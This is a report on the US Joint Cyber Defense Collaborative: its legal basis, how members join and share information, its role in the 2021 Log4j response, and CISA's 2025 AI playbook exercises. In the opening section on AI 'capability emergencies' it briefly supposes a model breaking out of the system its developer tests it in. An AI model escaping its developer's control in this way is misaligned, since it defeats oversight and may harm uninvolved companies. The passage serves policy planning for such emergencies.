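# The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a model for joint government and AI developer response

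## What is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and how does it work?

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a partnership through which the United States government and private companies plan for cyberattacks and respond to them together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, launched it in August 2021 and runs it. Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have joined voluntarily and work alongside the FBI, the National Security Agency and other federal bodies.

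CISA is the civilian agency that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems, hospitals and telephone networks. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA Pushes Collaborative Strategy to Strengthen Cyber Defenses*, it focuses on federal systems but passes the same guidelines and warnings on to state governments. Private companies own most critical infrastructure, so CISA depends heavily on what they choose to tell it.

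Much of this work concerns software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. The makers fix it with a patch, an update that every user then has to install. Attackers exploit the delay after a flaw is discovered and before users install the patch, and no single organisation can eliminate that delay. The maker can write the patch but usually cannot install it on customers' machines. The government may know that a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw but have little idea whose machines are exposed.

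A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Developers learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it once it exists, so a dangerous ability can surprise the people who built it. Call the result a capability emergency: a situation in which an AI model turns out to have an ability that could cause serious harm before ordinary procedures can respond. Three kinds matter most for comparison with the JCDC:

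- A model finds security flaws faster than people can fix them. Each flaw still needs someone to write a patch and many others to install it. A model that turns up thousands of flaws in a week leaves defenders with a long queue, and anyone who has a comparable model can find the same flaws and attack through them.
- A model acts outside its developer's control, for example by breaking out of the computer system in which the developer is testing it. The developer probably holds most of the evidence, while the harm may fall on a company that knew nothing of the test.
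- Someone steals a dangerous model, or is about to release one. A trained model is a set of files, and nobody can recall files once copies are circulating, so almost all the useful time is before the release or in the first hours after the theft.

These are like a bad software flaw in that one organisation has the knowledge and several others have the power to act on it. The JCDC is the US government's main attempt to deal with that problem in cyber defence.

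### From a planning cell to a partnership

The JCDC began as a planning proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy. In 2020 the commission concluded that federal cyber skills and legal powers were scattered across too many agencies, and that those agencies left private companies out of most of their planning and reacted to incidents one at a time. It thought a coordinated defence against a serious attack was unlikely to be timely or effective.

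The commission's remedy was a Joint Cyber Planning Cell inside CISA, with a central planning staff and representatives from every agency that had relevant powers. The Cell would write plans in advance for defending against major attacks, and the agencies would rehearse them routinely. The commission wanted companies involved above all where their ability to block a threat "rivals or exceeds" the government's. The Cell's plans would cover only defence and recovery, with sanctions, indictments and other ways of punishing an attacker left to the White House.

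The commission thought planning would need support, so it recommended a stronger public-private cyber centre at CISA and a shared data platform, the Joint Collaborative Environment. Agencies and companies would pool and analyse threat data on the platform, which was supposed to supply the planners with information.

Congress addressed planning first. Section 1715 of the 2021 defence authorisation act, part of a yearly series of military policy laws that often include cyber provisions, created a joint cyber planning office within CISA on 1 January 2021. Defense Daily's *Standup Of Joint Cyber Planning Office Key Priority For CISA This Year* reported that Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting head, called setting up the office one of the agency's top priorities for the year.

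The provision now stands at 6 U.S.C. 665b, the U.S. Code's *Joint cyber planning office* section, and it is short. The office must develop plans for "cyber defense operations", meaning defensive activities for a cybersecurity purpose, and the plans must serve both public and private organisations. Under the statute the head of the office has to:

- set up procedures with other agencies for keeping the plans current, and draw on those agencies' capabilities and powers;
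- develop the plans with private companies "to the greatest extent practicable", particularly where companies have the advantage;
- make the plans, where appropriate, take account of how an adversary might retaliate for American offensive cyber operations;
- help to rehearse the plans against realistic scenarios;
- support other agencies in preparing the procedures, further plans and agreements that they need to act fast;
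- support public and private organisations in carrying the plans out.

The commission had asked for planning of "defensive, non-intelligence" campaigns. Congress kept the office's own plans defensive but allowed it to help other agencies write "further plans", including plans for offensive and intelligence activities in support of cyber defence. This might matter to a company's lawyers, because the people the company works with at the office may also help plan offensive operations.

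The statute makes the office a federal body, made up of a central planning staff and representatives of federal departments. The office must "regularly consult" companies, along with state governments and information-sharing organisations. The statute does not provide for company membership, permanent communication channels, or a joint response team of government and industry analysts, and the name "Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative" does not appear in it.

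CISA added those things in practice. When it launched the JCDC on 5 August 2021, it used the planning office's authority but built a partnership with named corporate members. It has since described the JCDC's three core functions as planning, continuously exchanging information between government and companies, and jointly producing guidance for everyone else. Only planning is plainly the statutory job. Jim Langevin, a congressman who had served on the Solarium commission, welcomed the expansion. Inside Cybersecurity quoted him as saying that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, had "evolved" the commission's work and brought together its recommendations on planning and the fusion of intelligence.

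Congress wrote a planning duty into law, but the features people usually praise in the JCDC are mostly choices that CISA made afterwards. A later CISA director could change them without asking Congress, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the model.

### Who belongs, and how they join

Nine companies joined at launch: three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services), three telephone and network companies (Verizon, AT&T and Lumen) and three security firms (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye Mandiant). They focused first on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and attacks on cloud services, according to Defense One's *CISA launches joint cyber defense effort* (2021).

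CISA picked these companies for their view of infrastructure, which Easterly told Congress was one "that the government doesn't have and shouldn't have", as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Much of the argument for the JCDC is that the government shouldn't have this view itself. American intelligence agencies watch foreign networks, and Easterly did not want them watching domestic ones. A cloud company routinely sees attacks on its own customers and can share the pattern with the names removed, so the government can learn about domestic attacks without doing the surveillance itself.

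Membership then grew quickly. Three months after the launch, Easterly said that about 150 companies had offered to join, though that figure doesn't show how many CISA had admitted. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise the agency's director, gave the first firm count in *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). It reported 321 partner organisations on 6 May 2024, with direct representation from 12 of the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. By the third anniversary that August, the number had passed 340, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA's Clayton Romans Touts Accomplishments of JCDC*, citing the CISA official in charge of the JCDC.

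An organisation joins by writing to CISA and filling in a questionnaire. CISA says it welcomes any critical infrastructure organisation, and anyone else with "cybersecurity expertise and visibility", but it expects members to contribute. A company that only wants to receive warnings can use the alerts and services that CISA offers to everyone. Some participants get a limited partnership, which lets them exchange critical information without taking a full part. CISA wants companies to send working specialists in threat analysis, vulnerability handling or incident response, not lobbyists or policy staff.

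Almost three years after the JCDC began, it was still unclear how CISA chose its members. In June 2024, the advisory committee asked CISA to write down, within 60 days, its criteria for joining and staying. In October, Easterly (2024) agreed in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* and reported that the JCDC was studying its selection criteria and how members benefited. The study was to lead to smaller communities within the membership, organized by capability or shared problem, with artificial intelligence as one example.

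The committee also asked for a "smart Rolodex", a register of each member's expertise. Without one, it would be hard to find the right engineer among more than 300 members outside working hours. In October 2024, CISA was still filling in its member database and discussing a move to a system that the rest of the agency could read.

The statute requires six government bodies to have representatives in the planning office: the Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Cyber Command, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Others, including the departments of Defense, Energy and the Treasury, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, join for particular efforts. CISA says the JCDC also has contacts at more than 100 foreign cyber defence organisations. It also works with the Information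 Sharing and Analysis Centers, groups through which banks, hospitals or power companies warn each other of attacks.

The JCDC has a large membership but a small staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that it had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and maintain relations with other agencies. It also reported that a lapsed contract had just cut the number of contractors from more than 100 to 10. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that CISA as a whole was still recovering from workforce cuts in October 2026, when it promised deeper partnerships in a new strategic plan.

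### How members choose and write a joint plan

CISA decides each year which plans deserve the effort. It collects proposals and views from its own specialists, other agencies and the member companies, then publishes a short list of priorities. Eric Goldstein, then the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, announced the first list in *JCDC Focused on Persistent Collaboration and Staying Ahead of Cyber Risk* (2023). He conceded that the JCDC had until then proved itself mainly in reacting to emergencies, and argued that this was "necessary but not sufficient".

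The 2023 list had three themes. The first, systemic risk, had four projects: open-source software in industrial control systems, the security of companies that manage other firms' computers remotely, closer work with the energy sector, and the protection of network equipment at water utilities. The second theme was an overhaul of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, the federal document that sets out who does what in a major cyber incident. The third was a defence plan for civil society groups that foreign governments target, such as organisations that support journalists.

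The project on remote management shows the kind of problem that suits this approach. Many small utilities and local governments have no security staff and pay an outside firm to run their computers over the internet. An attacker who breaks into that firm can reach all its customers at once. A small water utility cannot fix this alone, and the government has no contract with the firm. The makers of the remote-access software, the firms that use it and CISA can address the problem together if someone convenes them and writes down who will do which part.

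CISA picks participants for each project by their expertise. Most efforts involve no more than 20 organisations, and many are much smaller. CISA defends this on the grounds that people in small groups trust each other more and speak more freely, and it shares the results with the wider community afterwards. CSC 2.0 (2024), which continues the Solarium commission's work, was less satisfied. It credited the JCDC with moving the government towards the shared data platform the commission had wanted, but pointed out that planning and coordination efforts typically involved fewer than 20 participants, and it was still asking Congress to put the platform into law. So a JCDC member is usually on a mailing list and in some chat channels, and only occasionally takes part in developing a plan.

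CISA's early fact sheet, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative*, lists the planning steps in order: find out what each side needs and can do, agree how to coordinate, settle on shared priorities, write the plan, and test it through exercises. The most common test is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented emergency. The advisory committee wanted the JCDC to hold coordination exercises at least twice a year. Easterly accepted that and named an exercise on artificial intelligence in September 2024 as the next one.

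Most of the 2023 projects led to a plan or planning effort. CISA's *JCDC Plans & Resources* lists a remote-management plan, work on open-source software in industrial systems, a planning effort for pipelines, material for high-risk communities and the national response plan. It also lists an incident response guide for the water sector, but this is not the equipment project originally planned. Goldstein had promised that the efforts would "measurably reduce" some of the country's worst cyber risks, but the list has only titles and descriptions, with no such measurements. It is evidence that the JCDC can get competitors and agencies to finish a document together, but it doesn't show whether the documents made anyone safer.

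For 2024, CISA moved to three broader areas: defending against skilled and persistent attackers (in practice mostly foreign states), raising the general standard of security, and anticipating the risks of new technology.

### What members exchange between emergencies

Plans take months, but day to day the JCDC works mostly through conversation, much of it on Slack, a commercial messaging service. Some channels are for a single sector, such as energy, and stay open indefinitely. CISA opens others for a limited time to work on one problem, and can set up smaller ones for sensitive operations. A few exist mainly so that everyone is already logged in when an incident occurs. For announcements that need no reply, CISA uses email and the Homeland Security Information Network, a government network. In 2024 it added new channels for priority incidents and a monthly summary of current projects for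 members.

Members mostly share fragments of information through these channels. For example, an analyst at one company sees an odd pattern of logins, posts it and asks whether anyone else has seen it. Another company recognises the internet address. CISA or the National Security Agency may be able to add information from its own sources, which is called enrichment. Goldstein told ExecutiveGov (2023) that the aim was to share information "persistently" between companies and several agencies at once, in contrast to the older practice of filing a report and hearing nothing back.

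In one case from the JCDC's second month, Palo Alto Networks found skilled attackers breaking into defence contractors through a flaw in a password-management tool, and shared the operational details through the JCDC before publishing its own report. Ryan Gillis, a vice president at the company, said in IT Brew's *How JCDC is building trust between public and private partners* (2022) that this let the government ask other companies and its own network defenders whether they saw the same signs. They could then strengthen their defences before the report alerted everyone, including the attackers. CISA issued an alert that September.

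A company will share information at that stage only if it can predict who will read it, because an early report may name a customer, describe an unpatched flaw, or be wrong. The JCDC therefore relies on the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of markings that show how widely recipients may share a document. Whoever first shares the information chooses the marking.

| Marking | Who may have the information |
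|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People within the recipient's own organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | People within the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, including peers and partner organisations, but never through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose a cloud company spots an attack in progress. It might describe the victim to five analysts on a call and mark that information RED. An hour later it could circulate the attacker's internet addresses as AMBER, so that security firms can protect their clients. Once a patch exists, CISA and the company can publish a joint advisory as CLEAR. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) explains that AMBER+STRICT rules out sharing with any outside party, so a security firm with thousands of clients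 can warn them under AMBER but not under AMBER+STRICT.

According to a guide to the protocol from EGI, a European federation for research computing, recipients must get explicit permission from the source to share information more widely than its marking allows, and the source may add its own restrictions. Millar, an adviser at CISA who helped lead the international group on the standard, attributes its success to simplicity, since a tired analyst can apply a colour correctly in a second.

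The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, manages the protocol, and CISA warns that the markings, unlike formal government classification, are not legally binding. A member who leaks an AMBER document loses the trust of the others and perhaps its place in the channel. That penalty works well in a small profession where the same people meet for years, but it is weaker when a single leak could be worth a great deal to the leaker or to a competitor.

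CISA also offers some legal protection. It does not release information that is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, such as trade secrets, and it tells members in its guidance that they may qualify for certain protections under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 if they meet the law's conditions.

### How a response starts

The Solarium commission had imagined a fairly formal sequence. Once someone identified an attack, the planning cell's prepared plans would inform options for the National Security Council to approve. The cell would then coordinate execution with the existing federal cyber centres. Each agency would already have had its part of the plan approved, so it could act at once.

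The JCDC works more loosely. CISA says that the procedures for activating a plan vary by plan and circumstance, and that CISA, another agency or a private member may carry it out, depending on the subject. The JCDC has no general alarm and no published threshold at which a problem becomes a JCDC emergency. It prepares some plans in advance and writes others, which CISA calls crisis action plans, for unforeseen emergencies.

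A response tends to grow out of an existing conversation, when a member or an agency raises the alarm in a channel. CISA brings in the organisations that make the affected product or can see the attack, if necessary in a smaller channel with stricter markings on what can be shared. The members compare evidence until they agree on what is happening and what users should do. Each then acts within its own remit: CISA publishes an alert, a software company ships a patch, a cloud provider blocks the attacker's addresses, and the FBI investigates. The JCDC worked roughly this way in December 2021, four months after its launch, when a flaw in the widely used Log4j software set off an emergency.

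Don Smith, who led threat research at the security company Secureworks, told IT Brew that the advantage was having "a group of people who already know each other" and already have a safe place to work. Ron Bushar of Mandiant said that joint advice from industry and government carries more weight than a government statement alone. Both were members praising their own group after one year, so their comments warrant some skepticism. But people who briefed the advisory committee in 2024 gave a similar account. They cited the exchange of intelligence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the example to build on, and said it ran in both directions and close to real time.

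The JCDC's effect on attackers is much harder to judge. In October 2021 CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency used information from members to issue guidance against BlackMatter, a ransomware group, and Easterly presented this to Congress as an early success. Within weeks, BlackMatter was reported to be shutting down. But the software company Emsisoft had found a flaw in the group's ransomware and had been quietly helping victims recover their files without paying, and some of the group's affiliates moved their extortion elsewhere, as The Washington Times reported. The guidance probably helped the organisations that followed it, but this record doesn't show how much it hurt BlackMatter.

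### What it cannot do

The JCDC does not make policy. CISA describes it as an operational body and sends questions of national cybersecurity policy elsewhere, chiefly to the Sector Coordinating Councils, through which each industry organises its dealings with the government. In 2024 the advisory committee noticed that policy people had joined anyway, and asked CISA to keep the daily work focused on actual and potential incidents. The restriction is practical, because engineers from rival companies can usually agree on how an attack works but would agree on much less if the same meeting were also drafting the rules for their industry.

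The JCDC awards no contracts. CISA keeps it wholly separate from federal purchasing, and membership neither helps nor harms a company that bids for government work. Membership is not an endorsement of a company's products either. Members keep their other ties to the government, such as those with the National Security Agency's centre for defence contractors or the Department of Energy's centre for energy companies. CISA sees the JCDC as the place where these separate efforts meet.

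The JCDC cannot order a company to do anything. Congress gave the planning office duties to coordinate, consult, rehearse and support, but no power to demand information, compel a patch or punish a refusal. A member may keep a discovery to itself, share it late, or leave. Some agencies in the JCDC can compel companies to act. The FBI and the Department of Justice, for instance, can seek warrants, and under the statute the planners are to draw on such authorities where appropriate. But the agencies keep those powers and use them under their own legal procedures, so an order to an unwilling company would have to come from one of them.

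## What did it do during the Log4j emergency of 2021?

Log4j is a small piece of free software that records what a program does, such as who logged in, which page a visitor asked for, and what went wrong just before a crash. Most large programs need such a record, and programmers who work in Java, a very common programming language, often use Log4j instead of writing that function themselves. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after hundreds of such projects. David Nalley, the foundation's president, told senators that Log4j had ended up in products as different as storage software and the video game Minecraft, according to the hearing record, *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023).

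In 2013 the volunteers accepted an outside contributor's addition that let Log4j look things up on other computers while it wrote a log entry. The new code did not check whether the entry came from someone trustworthy. An attacker who got a short line of text into the log could make the machine download and run the attacker's program. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), government analysts scored the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity because the attack was simple, needed no account on the machine and did not depend on a user's mistake. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It concluded that an experienced security reviewer could have caught the problem in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for such a review.

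Finding the flawed code was harder than fixing it. Apache gives Log4j away and keeps no list of who takes it, so it did not know whom to notify. Almost 7,000 other open-source projects relied on Log4j by mid-December 2021, and companies had built those projects into their own products. A hospital might know that it ran a scheduling system, but not that the system contained a reporting tool that contained Log4j. Apache's patch fixed only Apache's copy, so every company that had used the code had to find it in its own products, build an update and get customers to install it. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Vulnerabilities in Information Technology* (2021) pointed out that some vulnerable versions were nearly a decade old and were in software that nobody maintained any more. CISA estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were affected.

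A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, and was supposed to help organisations find components like Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used these lists, and none reported having found Log4j with them.

### The two weeks before disclosure

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation a description of the flaw and a demonstration that it could be exploited. The usual practice is to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but Apache judged this impractical for such widely used software, and its volunteers work in public anyway. By 29 November they were publicly reviewing code for a fix. They added the fix on 5 December and posted a trial version the next day without a security warning.

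On 9 December the Alibaba engineer wrote again that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to assume that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this. Reports of real attacks soon appeared on Twitter, and Apache brought its official release forward to 10 December. The Board later advised software projects to assume that a public code change that fixes a security flaw also reveals it.

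CISA learned of the flaw only on 10 December, according to The CyberWire's *CISA discusses progress on Log4shell (as other open-source vulnerabilities are reported)* (2022), so the JCDC had no part in finding it, fixing it or giving early warning of it. All of that depended on one engineer in another country choosing to tell Apache, and on a few volunteers.

Alibaba may have been punished for that choice. Chinese rules oblige companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, and Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December. Chinese and Western media then reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba from a partnership that shares threat information. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the Chinese government about a sanction but got no answer on that point. The Board worried that such punishments would discourage other researchers from reporting flaws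 directly to the developers who can fix them.

### Who did what after disclosure

On 11 December, Easterly announced a JCDC "senior leadership group" to coordinate action and give agencies and companies the same view of how far the flaw had spread and who was exploiting it (CISA, 2021). This is the earliest JCDC step with a public date. The Review Board's chronology does not date the members' first call.

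Members, agencies and outsiders were all working at once, and much of the work would have happened without the JCDC.

| Date (December 2021) | Through the JCDC | Government agencies under their own powers | Companies and volunteers on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No dated step | CISA issues an alert and adds the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that federal civilian agencies must fix | Apache releases the first fixed version; CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks publish advice |
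| 11 | CISA announces the senior leadership group | CISA scans for exposed systems and contacts organisations that may be vulnerable | Microsoft and Google publish advice; Google offers cloud customers a rule that blocks attacks |
| 13 | Members supply advice for CISA's guidance page | CISA opens the page and a public list of affected products, and holds a national call | Independent researchers help to build the list |
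| 14–18 | Members and agencies exchange findings on Slack | CISA issues an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies on the 17th | Apache fixes further flaws in two new versions |
| 20 | No dated step | CISA holds a second national call | Product makers continue to issue their own patches |
| 22 | Members' analyses feed into the international advisory | CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies of four other countries publish it | Product makers continue to issue their own patches |

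CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Google were all founding members of the JCDC, yet they published their first advice on their own websites within about two days of disclosure. They had customers and reputations to protect. Many of the people the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed had first heard of the flaw on social media, mainly Twitter.

The JCDC added a private exchange to the public one. CISA opened several Slack channels, including one where JCDC companies and other large technology firms shared attackers' methods and technical traces, and another for the federal agencies. SC Media's *CISA sees low levels of Log4j exploitation against agencies and critical infrastructure* reported that nearly 20 companies took part, and that the exchange had produced 14 analyses of the flaw and 17 submissions of technical data by 10 January 2022. Goldstein later gave the Review Board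 a different count, 17 threat analyses, and said CISA would otherwise have seen them only days later, when the companies published them. Members also gave CISA some material that they never published.

The list of affected products is harder to attribute. CISA hosted it on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could submit an entry. CISA (2021) said it had produced both the list and the guidance "through" the JCDC. But Goldstein told the Review Board that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre had given critical help in setting up the list, and many other researchers added to it afterwards. By 10 January it was approaching 3,000 products, and two volunteers had built a search tool because the list had become hard to use. It seems fairer to call it a CISA project with many outside contributors, some of whom were JCDC members.

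CISA also vetted some outside advice before passing it on. Because of the urgency, it shared other advice unchecked and told readers to verify it themselves.

CISA issued the emergency directive of 17 December under its own powers. It can give binding orders to about a hundred federal civilian agencies, and it told them to deal with the flaw within two weeks. It cannot order companies to do the same, so on a call with nearly 5,000 people on 20 December, Goldstein could only encourage everyone else to read the directive and consider similar steps.

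The advisory of 22 December is the best example of the JCDC contributing to a finished product. CISA (2021) issued it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, based on analyses and data from JCDC members. It put the technical details and remedies in one document, backed by five governments. It came out 13 days after disclosure, by which time Apache was on its third version of the fix.

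### What the witnesses told the Senate

On 8 February 2022, the Senate's homeland security committee heard four witnesses on the response to Log4j. Two of them, from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, credited the JCDC with speeding up the response, according to FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say*.

Cisco had faced a comparable emergency in 2014, when researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in another widely used piece of free software. Arkin (2022), in *Testimony of Brad Arkin, Senior Vice President, Chief Security and Trust Officer*, told the committee that Cisco had then needed 50 days to identify all its affected software and several more weeks to patch it. With Log4j, it did both within 10 days. Arkin said the JCDC had helped, as had lessons from earlier incidents and Cisco's own security work, but that "the key differentiator" was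 that Cisco could now see which software it used and where. The JCDC supplied information about the attacks that other companies were seeing, which helped Cisco decide what to protect first.

Cisco's figures are weak evidence that the JCDC in particular helped, because Cisco had spent the more than seven years between the two emergencies improving its tools. The JCDC could tell Cisco how attackers were behaving, but not which Cisco products contained Log4j.

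Jen Miller-Osborn of Palo Alto Networks credited the JCDC more broadly with faster responses across industries, and suggested that it could become a clearinghouse of advice for small and medium-sized businesses. Both witnesses' companies worked with the JCDC, so they were not neutral, but they were well placed to know whether the channels had been useful.

People further from the JCDC mentioned it less. Nalley's opening statement credited Apache's own volunteers and security team. In The Record's interview *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, Christian Grobmeier, one of Log4j's maintainers, was asked which private and government organisations had helped most. He thanked the researchers who had reported flaws, the companies that had written documentation, and Java developers on Twitter, and did not mention CISA or the JCDC. This is only weak evidence against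 the JCDC, which was helping Log4j's users rather than its maintainers, but it does show that much of the response happened outside the JCDC.

### The Review Board's findings, and its end

The fullest account of the emergency comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden had created by executive order. Log4j was its first case. Over 90 days the board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and it published its findings with 19 recommendations in July 2022. It was loosely modelled on the federal board that investigates plane crashes, but unlike that board, it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Apple, VMware and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies that declined its requests or did not reply.

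One cabinet department alone reported spending 33,000 staff hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. Organisations put off other urgent repairs to respond, and the Board worried that exhausted staff would leave the profession. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found that attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts predicted. The Board acknowledged that it was unsure of this finding, because many organisations kept no record of Log4j attacks, reporting was voluntary, and so many security researchers were scanning the internet that defenders often couldn't tell them from criminals.

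The Board reported that "a number of stakeholders" had called the JCDC an important catalyst for sharing information. The footnotes to that sentence cite the federal government's chief information security officer, who was a member of the Board, and an unnamed executive at a security company. Four of the Board's 15 members worked for companies that had founded the JCDC (Google, Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks), and another was a senior CISA official. Easterly had commissioned the review. The finding may still be accurate, but it did not come from an outside audit of the JCDC.

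Most of the recommendations concerned ordinary security work, such as keeping an inventory of software and paying for the upkeep of open-source projects. Two are relevant to the JCDC. The Board wanted CISA to ask JCDC members to measure Log4j attacks periodically, which would have filled part of the gap in the data. It also wanted regulators to use their legal powers to support CISA's advice. The Federal Trade Commission had already done so on 4 January 2022, when it warned companies that it would pursue those that failed to protect consumers' data from Log4j. CISA told the Board of anecdotal reports that this warning had prompted a lot of patching.

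On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In the memo, the department's acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the same order removed the department's advisers on AI safety. The Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of attacks on American telephone companies, at the time, SecureWorld reported.

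Four Democratic senators later asked the department to revive the Board, according to MeriTalk. Its future was still undecided in September 2025. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, called it vital to national cybersecurity and wanted the administration to improve on the original design. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of new members. Without members, the Board that reviewed the JCDC's work on Log4j could not review its response to an emergency of similar size now.

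### How much credit the JCDC deserves

The evidence best supports a narrow claim, that the JCDC got companies' findings to CISA some days earlier than they would otherwise have arrived, and that this probably made CISA's advice better informed. Even the estimate of "days" comes from Goldstein, who ran the CISA division responsible. But the mechanism is plausible, a member company independently described the Slack channels as useful in both directions, and CISA could point to specific documents it had received.

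Defenders wanted that advice. They were getting too many alerts from researchers, vendors, journalists and several governments, and some went out of date within days as Apache issued new versions. People told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they valued CISA's guidance because they could trust it and act on it. If the JCDC made that guidance more accurate, it helped many organisations that had never heard of the JCDC.

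The claim that the JCDC kept the damage low is much harder to support, because nobody knows exactly how much damage there was. In January 2022 Easterly told reporters that skilled attackers might already have broken in and be waiting for defenders to relax. She pointed to the credit agency Equifax, where intruders had used a similar flaw months after its discovery. Even if attackers did use Log4j less than expected, there are several possible explanations, including the thousands of people who patched systems over a December weekend without any contact with the JCDC.

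Nobody measured whether JCDC members patched faster than similar companies outside it, and the result would be hard to interpret because the members were already among the most capable security companies in the world. Britain and Israel offer a rough comparison at best. Britain's cyber agency used a scoring system developed after an earlier emergency to decide how much response was needed, and held an open question session for defenders. Israel's agency combined scans of networks with data from internet providers, and assigned dedicated staff to critical infrastructure. Israeli officials told the Review Board that they had closed the flaw relatively quickly. Both agencies were describing their own performance, but their accounts fit with Cisco's. Prior preparation and knowing what software you run seem to have mattered at least as much as belonging to a particular partnership.

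### Why cooperation was easy

Responding to Log4j took great stamina, but cooperating on it was fairly easy, partly because of four conditions. It matters for any AI version of the JCDC whether the same conditions would hold.

From 9 December everyone, including attackers, knew about the flaw, so companies could discuss it with rivals and the government without fear of revealing a secret. Members still had sensitive information to share, such as what they saw on customers' networks. The JCDC was not involved during the two weeks before the flaw became public.

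Apache released a patch almost immediately. People disagreed a lot about which machines to fix first and what to do when a product had no update yet, and Apache's repeated new versions wore them out. But everyone knew the remedy, and the JCDC never had to broker an agreement on whether Log4j was dangerous or what would count as solving the problem.

The members had a common interest because nearly all of them used Log4j or had customers who did, and criminals were attacking all of them. The flawed code belonged to a charity run by volunteers, so no member had to defend its own product against the others. Competition to publish the best analysis could have discouraged security companies from sharing, but they lost little by giving CISA a draft a few days early because they could still publish it under their own names.

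Finally, no member had to stop selling its main product. CISA never had to ask Microsoft to close its cloud or Cisco to withdraw its routers. Cloud and software companies could ship a security update and tell customers about it. Some organisations did take systems offline for a while, and staff costs were heavy.

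## What does the 2025 AI playbook ask companies and government to do?

On 14 January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a 33-page guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. CISA wrote it mainly for JCDC members, but also for others who develop, sell or use AI. It uses the methods of the Log4j response for a new kind of product. Every action in the playbook is voluntary.

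### The exercises behind the playbook

CISA developed the playbook through JCDC.AI, a planning effort within the JCDC for AI providers, firms that sell security for AI systems, and operators of critical infrastructure. The group held two tabletop exercises in 2024.

The first took place on 13 June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours, and more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry took part. CISA named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and Scale AI among the participants, along with Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and four smaller companies that specialise in protecting AI systems. Anthropic and Google are not named, but the list ends with "other leading technology firms", so they may have attended. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CISA did not mention the AI Safety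 Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently set up to test advanced models.

Participants talked through a cyberattack on a system that depends on AI. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which is normal for such exercises, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA later posted the first scenario on its website. An executive at Palo Alto Networks described the simulated attack as the "compromise of a critical AI system".

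The only gap that anyone described publicly was that CISA and the companies did not always know whom to call. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the JCDC, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA identify the right private-sector contacts for an AI incident, and had helped companies identify the right contacts in government. Eight days earlier, CISA's advisory committee had asked for a register of members' expertise for much the same reason.

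Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters. Easterly had given its date as September 2024. Scale said more than 90 experts took part, from government, finance, technology firms and unnamed "leading AI companies". This time the participants had a draft of the playbook to try out. They included critical infrastructure organisations that were already using AI. Cisco also took part, and credited the exercise with making the playbook practical.

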